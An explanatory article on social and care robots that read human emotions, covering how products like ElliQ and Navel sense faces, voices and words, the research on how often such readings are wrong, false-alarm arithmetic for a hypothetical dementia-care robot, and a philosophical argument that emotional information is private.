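# Robots that read and respond to human emotions: privacy, responsibility and trust

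## How robots read and respond to emotion

A social robot is a physical robot whose main work is to interact with people through speech, gesture, touch or facial expression. The International Federation of Robotics' *Social Robotics in Long-Term Care* (2026), a case study of two German care homes, distinguishes social robots on this basis from care robots that help with physical tasks. Bendel and Kreis, in *Grundlagen zu sozialen Robotern und zu Emotionen und Empathie*, part of a Swiss technology-assessment study, define a social robot as a machine that imitates a living being to produce certain thoughts, feelings and actions in the person it deals with.

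Some of these robots also estimate how the person in front of them feels and adjust their behaviour in response. The techniques come from affective computing, the branch of computer science concerned with recognising, simulating and influencing emotion. Rosalind Picard of MIT named the field in the 1990s. The textbook *Foundation of Affective Computing & Interaction* (Fu, 2025) covers the face, the voice, brain signals and the electrical signals of heart and muscle before turning to social robots.

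A robot's sensors record outward signs of emotion, called expressions, rather than the feeling itself. A camera can record a smile, a microphone a raised voice, and an electrode a faster pulse. Software uses these expressions to infer the felt state, what the person actually feels. The robot's output, whether a label, a score or a sentence, is called a reading, and a reading that does not match the felt state is a misreading.

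### What the makers say their robots sense

ElliQ, from the Israeli company Intuition Robotics, is a care companion for older people who live alone. It looks like a small lamp with a swivelling head beside a touch screen. *Forget Gen Z* (Quiroz-Gutierrez, 2026) reported that it costs from $40 a month plus a $250 initiation fee. Intuition Robotics lists two cameras, four microphones and a temperature sensor, and advertises responses to voice, gaze and touch. According to the company's *ElliQ Privacy Policy* (2025), the cameras and microphones monitor the surroundings to detect whether the user is near and to help decide whether to start a conversation. *Building a Companion* (Berlinger, 2026) classes ElliQ as a "semi-embodied" robot, one that shares the user's room but cannot move around it, partly because it can notice someone and speak first.

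Intuition Robotics calls "emotional intelligence" the core strength of its robot, ElliQ. As its chief executive, Dor Skuler, described it to Wessling (2025) in *Emotional intelligence is ElliQ's core strength, says Intuition Robotics*, this is largely timing and memory. ElliQ starts about 60% of interactions and brings up remembered details to nudge users towards goals they have set themselves.

Navel, a robot from the Munich start-up Navel Robotics, comes closer to reading emotion in the ordinary sense. It is 72 centimetres tall, with a knitted hat and a childlike voice, and care homes use it for conversation. An algorithm gauges emotion from people's faces, according to Worldcrunch, and the robot keeps a profile of each person's hobbies, wishes and worries. Care homes had 100 of the robots in daily use by early 2026, according to company figures in heise online's *Soon 100 social robots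 from Navel Robotics in use*.

Miko 3 and Miko Mini are robots for children. Under Miko's *Privacy policy* (2026), users agree that the company may collect their "face, voice and emotional states". It is unclear what "emotional states" covers, and two US senators, Marsha Blackburn and Richard Blumenthal, asked the company about this in a February letter from the Office of Senator Blackburn (2026). The policy Miko posted on March 30 still includes the phrase. Its detailed schedule of children's data lists voice snippets, camera images, transcripts and game scores, but has no entry for emotions.

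Abi is a brightly coloured humanoid robot from the Australian company Andromeda. In company text carried by iTWire, Andromeda announced Abi for 22 Australian aged care homes and said it can "understand and express emotions", recognise faces and remember conversations from months ago. UC Davis (2026) has begun a nurse-led study of Abi in American dementia care.

A humanoid from Realbotix receives visitors at an Ericsson showroom in Plano, Texas. In January, Realbotix (2026) advertised eyes that detect movement and emotions. In April, it launched the camera system under the name Vinci and said the robot also recognises returning users and tracks their engagement. It pitched the resulting data to customers as business reporting.

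All of this is sales language, and it can greatly overstate what the hardware does. Energize Lab's Eiliko, a charm robot about 6.5 centimetres tall that clips onto a bag, reacts to "even your mood", according to Notebookcheck's *Eiliko*. Its listed sensors are touch, a microphone and motion detection. Without a camera, it would have to infer mood from the owner's voice or handling.

### From sensor to features

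A Worldcrunch reporter at Diakonie Lilienthal, a home for people with disabilities in northern Germany, watched a resident named Klaus work on a 3,000-piece puzzle of the New York skyline. The robot Navel asked him whether he had a favourite puzzle, then asked about the pieces. Klaus complained to his supervisor that they were all difficult. The reporter supposed that Navel would remember Klaus the next day as the man who likes puzzles, and probably also that he had been stressed.

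Before the robot can label Klaus "stressed", its cameras and microphones have to record him as a stream of images and sound samples. Designers usually put both in the head. Aldebaran's *PEPPER*, the specification for an older humanoid, lists one camera in the mouth, another in the forehead and four microphones around them. Some information is lost at this stage. Navel, for example, struggles when light comes from behind a person, and it cannot listen while it is speaking. Software then reduces the images and the sound to separate sets of features, which are numbers that a later stage can work with.

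**Face.** Engineered Arts, a British maker of expressive humanoids, documents this step for its older robots. Software tracks head pose, gaze direction, eye closure and the contours of the mouth, chin and eyebrows. It converts these into action units, the elementary muscle movements of the Facial Action Coding System, which the psychologist Paul Ekman helped create. Raised lip corners are action unit 12, for example, and lowered brows are unit 4. Up to this point, the software has only measured the face. Labeling Klaus "stressed" because his brows are down is an inference, and it may be wrong, because people also lower their brows when they concentrate on a jigsaw or cannot see the pieces well.

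Many newer systems skip the action units and use a neural network, trained on labelled images, to infer emotion directly from a face. Vasiliu, Cortis and colleagues, who propose a design for emotion-aware care robots in *CASIE*, describe such networks as well established but little used in healthcare robots. Because one network does both the measurement and the inference, nobody can point to the facial movement, such as a raised eyebrow, that decided the result.

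**Voice.** Software measures pitch, loudness, speaking rate, pauses and how sound energy is spread across frequencies. These features indicate how agitated a speaker is more reliably than whether the speaker is pleased or upset, since delight and fury both raise pitch and volume. People also raise their pitch and volume when talking to someone who is hard of hearing. Vasiliu and colleagues list noise, unfinished sentences and mixed languages or dialects among the difficulties in care settings.

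A contact sensor can measure the pulse directly. A camera can estimate it from a distance, because each heartbeat pushes blood into the skin and blood absorbs green light. The software averages the green value of the forehead and cheeks in every video frame, removes slow drift, and keeps only fluctuations in the range of possible heart rates, roughly 0.7 to 4 cycles per second. Multiplying the strongest remaining frequency by 60 gives the heart rate in beats per minute, so 1.2 cycles per second is 72 beats per minute. The colour change is too small to see. Movement and flickering light easily obscure it, and the signal is weaker on darker skin.

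Measuring skin conductance requires contact with the skin. Two electrodes on the fingers or palm apply a tiny voltage and measure the current. Conductance, the ratio of current to voltage, rises as the sweat glands fill. The nervous system activates these glands during arousal, so conductance rises a second or more after either a fright or a good joke.

Both signals therefore measure the body's activation, from which emotion can only be inferred. A fast pulse may come from climbing stairs or a fever. Beta-blockers, which many older people take, slow the heart and can hide the faster pulse that comes with real alarm. ElliQ's maker lists physiological data among the information it may hold, but its examples, such as blood pressure results, come from the user's own reports or linked services.

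**Conversation.** A speech recogniser turns audio into text, and a language model or a simpler classifier analyses the words. Apart from transcription errors, the software captures what the person said. Words are the only channel through which someone can state a feeling outright, as in "I miss my wife". But people also say they are fine when they are not, and complain because they want company. Worldcrunch reports that Klaus soon lost interest in the robot's questions and wanted his supervisor's attention instead. A transcript about difficult puzzle pieces would not show that.

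### What a reading looks like

The oldest form of reading is a category. Ekman's list has six basic emotions (anger, disgust, fear, happiness, sadness and surprise), and Robert Plutchik's, which Vasiliu and colleagues use, has eight. The network gives each category *i* a raw score *z<sub>i</sub>* and typically turns the scores into shares:

*p<sub>i</sub>* = exp(*z<sub>i</sub>*) / Σ<sub>*j*</sub> exp(*z<sub>j</sub>*)

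The robot's software gives each emotion on a fixed list a share. The shares add up to one, and the largest becomes the label. Suppose a man's face yields 0.41 for sadness, 0.33 for anger, 0.20 for neutral and 0.06 for everything else. The robot reports "sad" and discards the close score for anger unless its designers keep the shares. If the list has no entry for "concentrating", the robot must label a man who is concentrating as something else.

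A robot can also rate emotion on two scales instead of choosing from a list of emotions. Valence runs from unpleasant to pleasant and arousal from calm to excited, often from −1 to 1, so each reading is a point on a plane. Klaus's reading might be (−0.3, 0.4), meaning that his mood is mildly unpleasant and he is somewhat worked up. The scales suit gradual change, such as a resident's mood sinking over an afternoon. They are poor at distinguishing anger from fear, because both are unpleasant and excited, so some models add a third scale, dominance, for how much in control the person feels.

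A language model can instead describe the person in free text, such as "Klaus seems frustrated with the puzzle and may want help." Unlike a label or a pair of numbers, this description can include a cause and context. But it has no fixed scale, so staff cannot easily compare Monday's description with Tuesday's, and the model may add a plausible cause that no sensor recorded.

In *How to make a robot social?*, BLUESKEYE AI calls the output of the face and voice software it sells to robot makers "apparent emotion". That is the accurate name for all these forms because each describes how the person appears.

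### Choosing a response and showing a feeling

The simplest way for a robot to act on an emotional reading is to follow a rule. An'an is a panda robot that Xi'an Jiaotong-Liverpool University (XJTLU) developed with a company called Mind with Heart Robotics. XJTLU's *‘Cyber panda’ to offer emotional support* (2026) describes An'an playing nostalgic music for a resident who has sat listlessly for too long and encouraging a child who seems frustrated. ElliQ instead uses algorithms that combine many signals into a confidence score for whether this is a good moment to interrupt. The score determines how intrusive the robot will be, from showing a light or a message on the screen to turning its head and talking.

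When a language model writes the robot's reply, the emotion reading can be included in the model's input text, and the designers' instructions determine how the model uses it. In its Danish product sheet, *navel den empatiske robot til pleje og omsorg*, Navel Robotics promises empathy and positive answers even when the user's mood is low. This is a design choice, and another designer might have the robot stay quiet with a sad person or fetch a human. Vasiliu and colleagues want the choice of response to depend on more than the person's current emotion, so their design also tracks mood over the long term.

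The robot then displays an emotion of its own. Designers make these displays easy to recognise. In interviews about the robot Miko's face, Wairagkar (2022) found that people recognised more than 90% of its expressions. That figure does not measure how well a robot recognises people's emotions.

A robot can choose which emotion to display quite mechanically. For its home robot Zenbo, ASUS gave developers 24 facial expressions and a rule that 80% of the emotions shown should be positive and 20% negative. Developers could link one situation to several emotions and weight each one to set its probability, so Zenbo's response was partly random. Researchers at the Korean institute UNIST have since built a robot whose displayed emotion changes gradually, which they think makes it feel more like a living thing.

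### Where the data goes and who is involved

An exchange like the one with Klaus can leave behind emotional records, meaning any stored recording, reading or profile that contains information about a person's feelings. Other records may remain after the video is deleted. According to Mozilla Foundation's *Moxie Robot*, a review of an earlier children's robot, images of the child never left the machine, but "Facial Expression Datapoints" extracted from them did.

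Makers split the work between the robot and remote servers in different ways. Navel generally stores data on the device and does some of its processing there and the rest on European servers. Miko may send a child's speech out for transcription, but the training that lets it recognise a face or a wake word stays on the robot. Intuition Robotics keeps ElliQ's data in other companies' cloud storage. Makers use the cloud mainly because large language models usually need more computing power than a small robot carries, but this adds delay and makes the robot dependent on Wi-Fi. Vasiliu and colleagues, who note that people can answer each other within about 250 milliseconds, want robots to do basic language processing on board in case the connection fails.

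So one robot involves a good many parties. Worldcrunch's account of Navel is detailed enough to name them:

| Party | For Navel | Its part |
| --- | --- | --- |
| Maker | Navel Robotics | Designs the robot, its face and its profiles, and sends updates |
| Model supplier | OpenAI | Supplies the language model, GPT-4o mini at the time |
| Cloud host | Microsoft | Runs the model on its servers |
| Institution | The care home | Buys or leases the robot, decides when to use it, uploads details such as visits and meals |
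| User | The resident | Talks to the robot and appears in its profiles |
| Bystander | Anyone else in range | Gets recorded or answered without having started anything |

Robots can also pick up what bystanders say. When a nurse whispered in passing that she was heading home, Navel broke off its conversation with a resident to talk about her leaving. In a private home, the household takes the institution's place, and people and organisations outside the home may also be involved. ElliQ lets approved relatives and caregivers send messages and make video calls. According to The Robot Report, ElliQ's maker can also track a user's independence and share the results with long-term care providers or Medicaid, the US public health programme for people on low incomes.

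### A care-home example

Suppose a care home puts a companion robot in the room of Mrs Keller, a hypothetical resident who is 84 and has dementia. Face and voice software from an outside supplier runs on the robot, and transcripts of her speech go to a language model in the cloud. Every few seconds the robot produces three distress scores between 0 and 1, for face (*F*), voice (*V*) and words (*W*), and combines them:

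*D* = 0.4*F* + 0.4*V* + 0.2*W*

If *D* stays above 0.6 for twenty seconds, the robot speaks to her soothingly and sends an alert to the night nurse's phone. It also saves the scores to her profile.

Parts of a system like Mrs Keller's already exist. University of New Hampshire researchers are testing a dementia-care robot in homes, where sensor data can trigger reminders, alerts or assistance. Navel mostly works with a member of staff beside it. The International Federation of Robotics describes a pilot in which staff started and accompanied the sessions. Mrs Keller's robot, however, works alone at night, when the home has the fewest people to check on her.

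On Monday Mrs Keller wakes and cries aloud for her late husband. The software scores her face at 0.8, her voice at 0.7 and her words at 0.5, so *D* is 0.70 and the nurse comes. On Tuesday she cries silently with her face in the pillow. The scores are 0.2, 0.1 and 0, so *D* is 0.12 and nobody comes. On Wednesday evening she and her visiting daughter laugh at the radio until they are gasping. The software scores Mrs Keller's screwed-up face at 0.7, her shrieks at 0.8 and her words at 0.1, so *D* is 0.62 and the nurse leaves another resident to hurry over.

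## How often the readings are wrong, and why

Mrs Keller's robot made two mistakes in three days, for different reasons. On Tuesday its camera and microphone missed her silent crying. On Wednesday they recorded her laughter accurately, but the software classified it as distress.

A robot that acts on an emotional reading relies on three claims, any of which can be false while the other two are true. The detection claim is that its sensors and software correctly register an expression, such as a lowered brow or a raised voice. The inference claim is that this expression indicates a particular feeling. The response claim is that the robot's next action is appropriate for a person with that feeling.

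Detection failed on Tuesday and inference failed on Wednesday. Suppose that on Thursday only the response fails. Mrs Keller cries quietly after a phone call about her husband's grave. The robot detects the crying and correctly reads it as grief, but it plays dance music when she wants her daughter or silence. The panda robot An'an plays nostalgic music for a listless resident, which is the right response only if the resident wants music. Researchers have mostly studied detection and inference, where they can count errors.

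### Detecting the expression

Software is most accurate when it only has to measure facial movements. The review *Emotional Expressions Reconsidered* (Barrett, Adolphs and colleagues, 2019) reports that programs for coding facial action units agree with expert human coders more than 90% of the time on well-lit, frontal, posed photographs. When 38 algorithms competed on less controlled images in 2017, accuracy fell below 83%.

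Their F1 score was below 0.65. F1 runs from 0 to 1 and combines the share of the software's detections that were right with the share of real movements it found. Accuracy is higher than F1 here because most action units are absent from most faces, and accuracy counts every correctly reported absence. This also inflates the accuracy of distress alarms, as the night-shift figures below show.

Software has improved since 2017, but it is still judged against human coders, whose agreement on individual action units is only about 0.80. A program that matched them perfectly would also repeat their mistakes.

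### From the expression to the felt state

Barrett and colleagues argue that a scowl reveals anger only if people scowl in most instances of anger (reliability) and rarely scowl when they feel something else (specificity). The pattern must also hold across cultures and situations, and there must be independent evidence that the person was angry.

In a typical experiment, researchers show someone a photograph or film clip chosen to evoke an emotion, ask how the person feels, and record the face. Barrett and colleagues cite a meta-analysis of 76 such studies with 4,487 participants. On average, the predicted face appeared in 22% of emotional episodes, ranging from 11% to 35% depending on the emotion. The correlation between the strength of the expression and the measure of the emotion averaged 0.31.

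Durán and Fernández-Dols published their full analysis in 2021 as *Do Emotions Result in their Predicted Facial Expressions?* They found an average co-occurrence of 0.13 between emotions and their predicted expressions when they counted only complete expressions, and 0.23 when they included partial ones. The correlation between felt and shown intensity was 0.30. Disgust had the closest link to its predicted face and surprise the weakest. These results do not independently confirm the 2019 review, which took its numbers from an earlier version of their work.

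A published reply, *Emotions do reliably co-occur with predicted facial signals* (2023), accepts the data but rejects the conclusion. It points out that the association is as much as 1.5 times the average effect in social psychology, and larger than 76% of meta-analytic effects across personality and social psychology. This comparison does show that emotions and facial expressions are connected to some degree.

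But a robot has to judge one person at one moment, which requires much more than a connection between expression and feeling. If the intensities of expression and feeling have a correlation of 0.30 and both follow a bell curve, someone whose expression is stronger than average has about a 60% chance of also having a stronger-than-average feeling. Guessing without seeing the face would be right 50% of the time. The experiments may understate the link, since a film clip in a laboratory evokes something milder than bereavement, and real grief may show more plainly.

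Specificity is harder to assess because most of the studies didn't record how often the predicted face appeared without the emotion, which designers of a distress alarm need to know. The review does give examples. People can produce the Duchenne smile, which crinkles the eyes and supposedly marks real happiness, when they are not happy. They can also scowl when they are confused or concentrating, as Klaus might have been over his jigsaw.

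Even professional actors do not consistently make the standard face for each emotion. *Professional actors demonstrate variability, not stereotypical expressions, when portraying emotional states* analysed photographs of actors responding to detailed scenarios covering 13 emotion categories. Only the expressions for fear, happiness and surprise showed moderate reliability and specificity.

Measuring the body does not solve the problem. Barrett and colleagues summarise meta-analyses covering hundreds of experiments and find no set of bodily changes that reliably accompanies any one emotion. Skin conductance can rise, fall or stay level in anger, and it rises in many other states. Some studies report distinctive patterns, but others fail to reproduce them, even with the same methods and similar participants.

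Scientists still disagree about why the link between emotions and facial expressions is so loose. *The emotion–facial expression link* (Tcherkassof and Dupré, 2020) describes one camp that regards emotions as genetically hardwired and genuinely displayed on the face, and another that regards them as socially constructed. Developers of several automatic tools have assumed that the link holds. Doubts about that assumption have reached legislators, including the drafters of the EU's AI Act.

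### Who supplies the right answer

To count misreadings, researchers need to know what the person actually felt, which nobody can observe directly. Barrett and colleagues describe the problem as circular, because a scientist looking for the bodily signature of anger must first decide when anger is present, and that decision rests on someone's judgement. Reported accuracy is therefore agreement with a label. The label may come from the instruction given to an actor, the opinion of observers or the person's own report, and the choice greatly affects the score.

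*Unrequited Emotions* (Wong, Talat and colleagues, 2026) surveyed 88 papers on recognising emotion in speech and found that 64% used at least one of the same six datasets, four of which consist of acted emotion. The most popular, IEMOCAP, appears in 41% of the papers and contains scripted and improvised dialogue by actors. Sixteen papers gave healthcare as a reason for the research, and 11 of those ran their tests almost entirely on acted speech. The most common reason the papers gave was to help machines converse, but none of the six datasets was built for that. People also express themselves more subtly to a chatbot than to another person.

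Annotators who never met the speaker often supply or check the emotion labels used to train these systems. Wong and colleagues argue that a system trained this way identifies how third parties perceive a speaker rather than what the speaker feels. In *Ethical considerations in emotion recognition technologies*, a review of 43 articles, Katirai (2023) reports the same mismatch between felt, expressed and perceived emotion, and adds that annotators bring their own biases to the labels.

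Third parties also disagree with each other about what a face expresses. In *Chehre*, Azari, Stanley and colleagues (2026) asked 203 students to act out 40 emojis on video, transferred their movements onto synthetic faces and had about 30 viewers label each clip. Agreement on the best label was 0.305 on Krippendorff's alpha, where 1 is perfect agreement and 0 is chance. The viewers came from a single university and were about 20 years old on average, so differences of age or country explain little of the disagreement. The study's design explains some of it, because all the candidate labels for a clip came from people's descriptions of the same emoji, and viewers often had to choose between similar labels such as "amazed" and "excited".

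The same team found that a persona written into a model's instructions changes how the model labels faces. Under an unfriendly and dominant persona, Qwen2.5-Omni labelled one clip as more desperate and annoyed. Navel Robotics promises an empathetic and positive robot, and instructions to behave that way may shift a robot's readings as well as its replies.

Two studies of written messages compared observers' emotion labels with the writers' own. *A Customer Journey in the Land of Oz* (2025) used staged customer-service conversations and found that participants' labels agreed with those of outside annotators at an alpha of only about 0.21. Some participants reported annoyance in messages that annotators took as neutral. *Can Third-parties Read Our Emotions?* (2025) had six people and five language models label each post with any of 27 emotions or "neutral". Neither the people nor the models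 captured what the writers said they had expressed. A robot that works from a transcript relies on the same kind of evidence.

### Scores for recent models

General-purpose models that accept images can now label facial expressions without special training. In *Rethinking Facial Expression Recognition in the Era of Multimodal Large Language Models*, Zhang, Li and colleagues (2025) tested 20 of these models on 11,072 face images from four existing collections. Annotators had labelled the images, and each question listed the possible answers. The best model, Gemini 2.5 Flash, got 61.55% right, compared with roughly 13% for random guessing.

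Accuracy varied widely between emotions. Most of the models scored above 80% on happiness, and almost all of them failed on contempt. Unpleasant emotions matter most for a care robot, and Gemini 2.5 Flash scored about 60% on sadness, 49% on anger and 43% on fear. GPT-5 scored only 23% overall, mostly because it failed to detect emotions in blurry pictures and answered "neutral". A robot that made this error in a dim bedroom would read a distressed resident as calm.

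These models date from 2025, and their successors are far stronger in general. Better models will probably score higher, but they cannot change how often sad people look sad.

Some general models evidently make little use of facial movement when they read emotion from video, though it should help them. *Why Do Vision Language Models Struggle To Recognize Human Emotions?* (2026) tested this by shuffling the frames of film clips, which show acted emotion. Two specialised emotion models fell from roughly 0.57 to 0.48 in average F1. Two general models from the Qwen family scored 0.46 and 0.43 with the frames in order and almost exactly the same with them shuffled, so they would have trouble telling a smile that is spreading from one that is fading.

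Scores also tend to fall when a model is tested on different material from what it was trained on. *SpEmoC* (2026) reports results for one model trained on each of three collections in turn and tested on all three. Trained on MELD, which comes from a television sitcom, the model scored 59 on MELD itself, 33 on a second collection and 26 on a third. These are F1 scores out of 100, weighted by how common each emotion is. In one other pairing, the model scored higher on MELD than on the collection it was trained on. A care-home bedroom differs more from a sitcom than the three collections differ from each other, so scores there may fall further.

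Emotion recognition from speech has a longer record. *Charting 15 years of progress in deep learning for speech emotion recognition* (Triantafyllopoulos, Batliner and Schuller, 2025) used recordings from a 2009 competition in which German children spoke to a robot dog that a hidden person controlled. The recordings, which five experts labelled, are unusually relevant because the speech is spontaneous and addressed to a robot. The team tried 43 audio models, tuned the best five and picked their best settings on the test data, which inflates the result. With five classes, the average share correct per class was 0.454, compared with 0.417 for the 2009 winners and 0.20 for guessing.

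The best model scored 0.65 at sorting podcast speech into four emotion classes, after the researchers had left out clips that the dataset's makers had marked because annotators disagreed on them. A model trained on the podcasts scored higher, 0.81, on acted German sentences it had never encountered, because acted emotion is easier to recognize. Adding city noise as loud as the speech cut one model's podcast score from 0.61 to 0.55, and a care-home lounge with a television on may be nearly as noisy.

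All of these results measure agreement with observers. In *What You Feel Is Not What They See*, El-Tawil, Sampath and Mower Provost (2026) trained voice and text models on observers' labels for podcast speech, then tested them against speakers' own ratings of their feelings. The speakers had recorded 273 spontaneous monologues and rated their feelings immediately after each one. The paper scores the models with a concordance coefficient, which is 1 when predictions match the ratings exactly and 0 when they are unrelated.

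For activation, another name for arousal, the voice model scored 0.48 against observers' ratings and 0.03 against the speakers' own. Voice software is supposedly best at detecting agitation, but on this test it detected how agitated people sounded and almost nothing of how agitated they felt. Scores against the speakers' own ratings were higher for valence, between about 0.26 and 0.34 for most models.

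El-Tawil and colleagues ran the same comparison on the IEMOCAP dataset, where actors rated their own emotions after watching recordings of themselves, much as an observer would. The models predicted these ratings much better, and the voice model scored 0.53 for activation and 0.42 for valence. Much of the published success in recognising "felt" emotion may depend on self-ratings made this way.

One result is strongly encouraging. El-Tawil and colleagues had a language model rate how much each passage mattered personally to the speaker, from 1 to 5. On passages rated 5, the model's predictions of self-reported valence scored 0.8 for the spontaneous monologues and 0.7 for the acted dialogues. On passages rated 1 or 2, its scores for the monologues fell to near zero. The researchers hand-checked only a tenth of the importance ratings, but the result still suggests that a robot is most likely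 to read emotions correctly when someone is talking about something that matters to them, and least likely during small talk.

### Whose expressions the software misreads

Average scores also don't show how much recognition varies from person to person. On the podcast data, Triantafyllopoulos and colleagues calculated a separate score for each speaker and compared the scores using the Gini coefficient, which economists use to measure income inequality. The average across models was 0.33, where 0 would mean that every speaker had the same score. Models with better overall scores tended to be somewhat fairer.

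Culture is one source of these differences. *Emotion Perception in Hadza Hunter-Gatherers* reports two studies in northern Tanzania that found little evidence that people everywhere see the same emotions in the same faces. Katirai's review adds that white Westerners do much of the labelling for software that companies sell internationally. In a European care home, this might affect a resident who grew up elsewhere or, equally, one whose carers did.

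Skin tone and age affect facial analysis, as they do the camera-based pulse measurement described earlier. Bryant and Howard, in *Ethical Considerations of Facial Expression Recognition AI for Human-Robot Interactions*, report that commercial systems have performed unequally by race and age, though they give no figures. Software trained mainly on younger faces may misread older ones, because permanent lines between the eyebrows can resemble a lowered brow.

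Facial paralysis causes errors because it prevents the movements the software uses to identify emotions. The standard description of a happy face requires raised cheeks and lip corners. A stroke often weakens one side of the lower face, so half the smile is missing, and the drooping corner of the mouth may register as a sign of sadness. Parkinson's disease can reduce movement across the whole face. The software then records a neutral face every day on someone who may be frightened.

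Observers may misjudge autistic people's facial expressions and voices, and software trained on the observers' labels learns the same mistakes. Self-report does not always solve this, because autistic people have difficulty putting their feelings into words more often than other people do. Katirai mentions a trial of an "emo-mirror" meant to help children, including autistic children, recognise emotions. Health professionals in the trial worried about the mirror's narrow range of emotions and about the children's discomfort.

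Dementia affects all three claims. A resident's expressions can become harder to interpret, and she may be unable to say what she feels now or felt an hour ago. Her agitation may also come from pain, noise or a full bladder, each of which needs a different response. According to Katirai, age, disability and nationality remain poorly represented in the data. A benchmark that includes few older or disabled people cannot provide an error rate for care home residents.

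### False alarms on the night shift

Suppose that Mrs Keller's robot is much better than the evidence above would lead anyone to expect. It detects 80% of real distress and raises a false alarm in only 10% of calm periods. What the nurse needs to know is how likely an alert is to be right, and that also depends on how common distress is. If *p* is the share of checks at which the resident is distressed, *s* the share of distress detected and *f* the false-alarm rate, then

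share of alerts that are right = *sp* / (*sp* + *f*(1 − *p*))

| In 1,000 checks | Distress in 5% of checks | Distress in 30% of checks |
| --- | --- | --- |
| Distressed | 50 | 300 |
| Correct alerts | 40 | 240 |
| Missed distress | 10 | 60 |
| Calm | 950 | 700 |
| False alarms | 95 | 70 |
| Share of alerts that are right | 40 of 135, about 30% | 240 of 310, about 77% |

Both columns describe the same robot. Its alerts are right three times out of ten for a resident who mostly sleeps well, and three times out of four for one in the middle of a crisis. On a test set with equal numbers of distressed and calm recordings, 89% of the same software's alerts would be right, which could make it look more reliable than it is for either resident.

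Overall accuracy is an even worse guide. At 5% prevalence, this robot is right in 89.5% of checks, but a robot that never sent an alert would be right in 95%.

On a ward where twenty residents each have a robot that checks for distress every ten minutes, a ten-hour night produces 1,200 checks. If residents are distressed in 5% of them, the nurse's phone receives 48 correct alerts and 114 false ones, or about one alert every four minutes, and the robots miss 12 episodes of distress. Answering every alert would leave the nurse no time for other work, but a nurse who learned to ignore them would miss the 48 correct ones.

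Designers who want to improve these numbers should reduce false alarms first. If the robot caught every episode of distress but still had a 10% false-alarm rate, only 34% of its alerts would be right. If it still caught 80% of episodes but its false-alarm rate fell to 1%, 81% of its alerts would be right.

The 80% could also mean that the robot detects 80% of distressed-looking faces, which is different from detecting 80% of distress. As a rough illustration, suppose a robot uses the face alone and the telltale expression appears in 22% of distress, the average in the studies that Barrett and colleagues cite. Suppose too that the expression never appears without distress, an assumption that favors the robot. At 5% prevalence, the robot then catches about a quarter of the distress, some of it by luck, and about 12% of its alerts are right. Sobbing is more visible than the mild emotions in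 those laboratory studies, so a real system would probably do better, by an amount that depends on the resident.

### What the defenders propose

Defenders of the technology can accept most of this and reply that the fault lies in a crude design, because the six textbook faces were always a poor guide and better measurement detects more. *How emotion is experienced and expressed in multiple cultures* analysed 45,231 videos of people reacting, recorded in North America, Europe and Japan, and identified 12 dimensions of facial expression that differentiate emotional experiences. This is good evidence that faces carry more information than the old categories capture. But a pattern that holds across tens of thousands of recordings can still leave any single recording ambiguous, as with the correlation of 0.30.

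A stronger reply is that the software could use context. If it had known that a comedy was on the radio and that the daughter was visiting, it might have read Wednesday's shrieks as laughter. In the study of professional actors, viewers judged the same photograph differently once they knew the scenario behind it, though this does not establish that their new judgement matched what anybody felt. The result for personally important speech supports the reply more directly, because the models' predictions came close to the speakers' own reports. But using more context means recording more, and Katirai cites a warning that systems which collect more context would also bring more invasive surveillance of people's emotions.

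Combining several channels can help a great deal if they tend to fail for different reasons. If two detectors each catch 80% of distress and raise false alarms in 10% of calm checks, as above, the robot could send an alert only when both fire. With independent errors, the pair would catch 64% of distress and raise false alarms in 1% of calm checks. At 5% prevalence, 77% of alerts would then be right. If half of one channel's false alarms also tripped the other, only about 40% would be right. Both the face and voice channels misread Wednesday's laughter because hard laughter looks and sounds like crying. Adding a channel that fails for different reasons, such as the person's words or a pressure sensor in the bed, helps more than adding a second camera.

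A robot could also learn over time what is usual for one person. Expressions vary so much between people that it makes more sense to compare Mrs Keller with her own usual behaviour than with an average stranger, and Triantafyllopoulos and colleagues name personalisation as a possible way to reduce the inequality between speakers. It would help most with permanent features, such as a drooping mouth or a naturally loud voice, which otherwise cause the same false alarm night after night. But somebody still has to label which nights were bad, and if that is the nurse, the robot learns the nurse's impression of Mrs Keller. Her dementia will also change what is usual for her, so last year's baseline may mislead.

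The simplest remedy is for the robot to ask the person how they feel. "Are you all right, Mrs Keller?" takes little effort to ask, and it puts her own account ahead of the software's guess. Self-reports can also be wrong, because the wording of the question affects the answer, memory distorts it, and some people cannot name what they feel. Mrs Keller might say she is fine out of politeness, or not understand the question. Still, a robot whose alerts are right only 30% of the time is much more tolerable if it quietly asks the person before calling a nurse, provided it still calls one when the person is confused or doesn't reply.

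Bryant and Howard describe a more modest design, which they call visible cue perception. The robot registers that a person is smiling but does not infer that the person is happy. Applied to Mrs Keller, the message on the nurse's phone would read "loud voice and crying sounds, 2.10 a.m., visitor absent" instead of "distressed". The robot can still mishear, and Bryant and Howard warn that visible cues can become stand-ins for mood. But the nurse, who knows that Mrs Keller's husband died in March, would make the inference herself.

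## Why information about emotions is private

On Tuesday Mrs Keller's robot didn't detect that she was crying because she had her face in the pillow. If the robot's aim is to detect distress, that is an error. But she may have turned away so that nobody would know, and then a better sensor would have taken away her choice to keep it private.

In *Emotional privacy*, a doctoral thesis in philosophy at Leiden University, Alexandra Prégent (2026) asks what would be wrong with emotion recognition that never made mistakes, worked in every culture and ran in real time. No such system exists. Prégent imagines one to set aside objections about accuracy, so any objection that remains must be to exposing people's feelings at all.

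### The argument, premise by premise

Her argument has six steps:

1. People use expressions to do things with each other, such as apologising, reassuring and keeping the peace, as well as to let out what they feel.
2. This works only if people have some say over how much others can tell about their feelings. Prégent calls this expressive discretion.
3. Expressive discretion lets people choose how to present themselves, keep roles such as surgeon and mother apart, and take part in shared practices such as public apology.
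4. These interests matter enough to people's well-being to ground a moral right.
5. A machine that exposes feelings whatever a person does with her face and voice destroys expressive discretion.
6. Such a machine therefore infringes a moral right, and anyone who wants to use it needs reasons strong enough to outweigh that right.

The argument that information about emotions is private rests mostly on the claim that people need to conceal some of what they feel. Prégent's *Technosocial risks of ‘ideal’ emotion recognition technologies* (2026), a related book chapter, describes someone who sincerely wants to make amends but is still irritated. If a device shows the other person "irritation", the apology may fail even though it was honest. Such a device could also undermine a doctor who hides her fear to calm a patient, or an exhausted night nurse who still speaks gently.

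Prégent disputes that exposing insincere apologies would improve the practice of apologising. She argues that police officers, doctors and funeral workers have to offer formal regrets to many families and cannot feel each one afresh, but still give the families something of value. This argument is convincing for condolences, but much less so for a relative who feigns affection to get at Mrs Keller's savings. Prégent can allow for such cases because the right she defends is pro tanto, meaning it always counts but other considerations can outweigh it.

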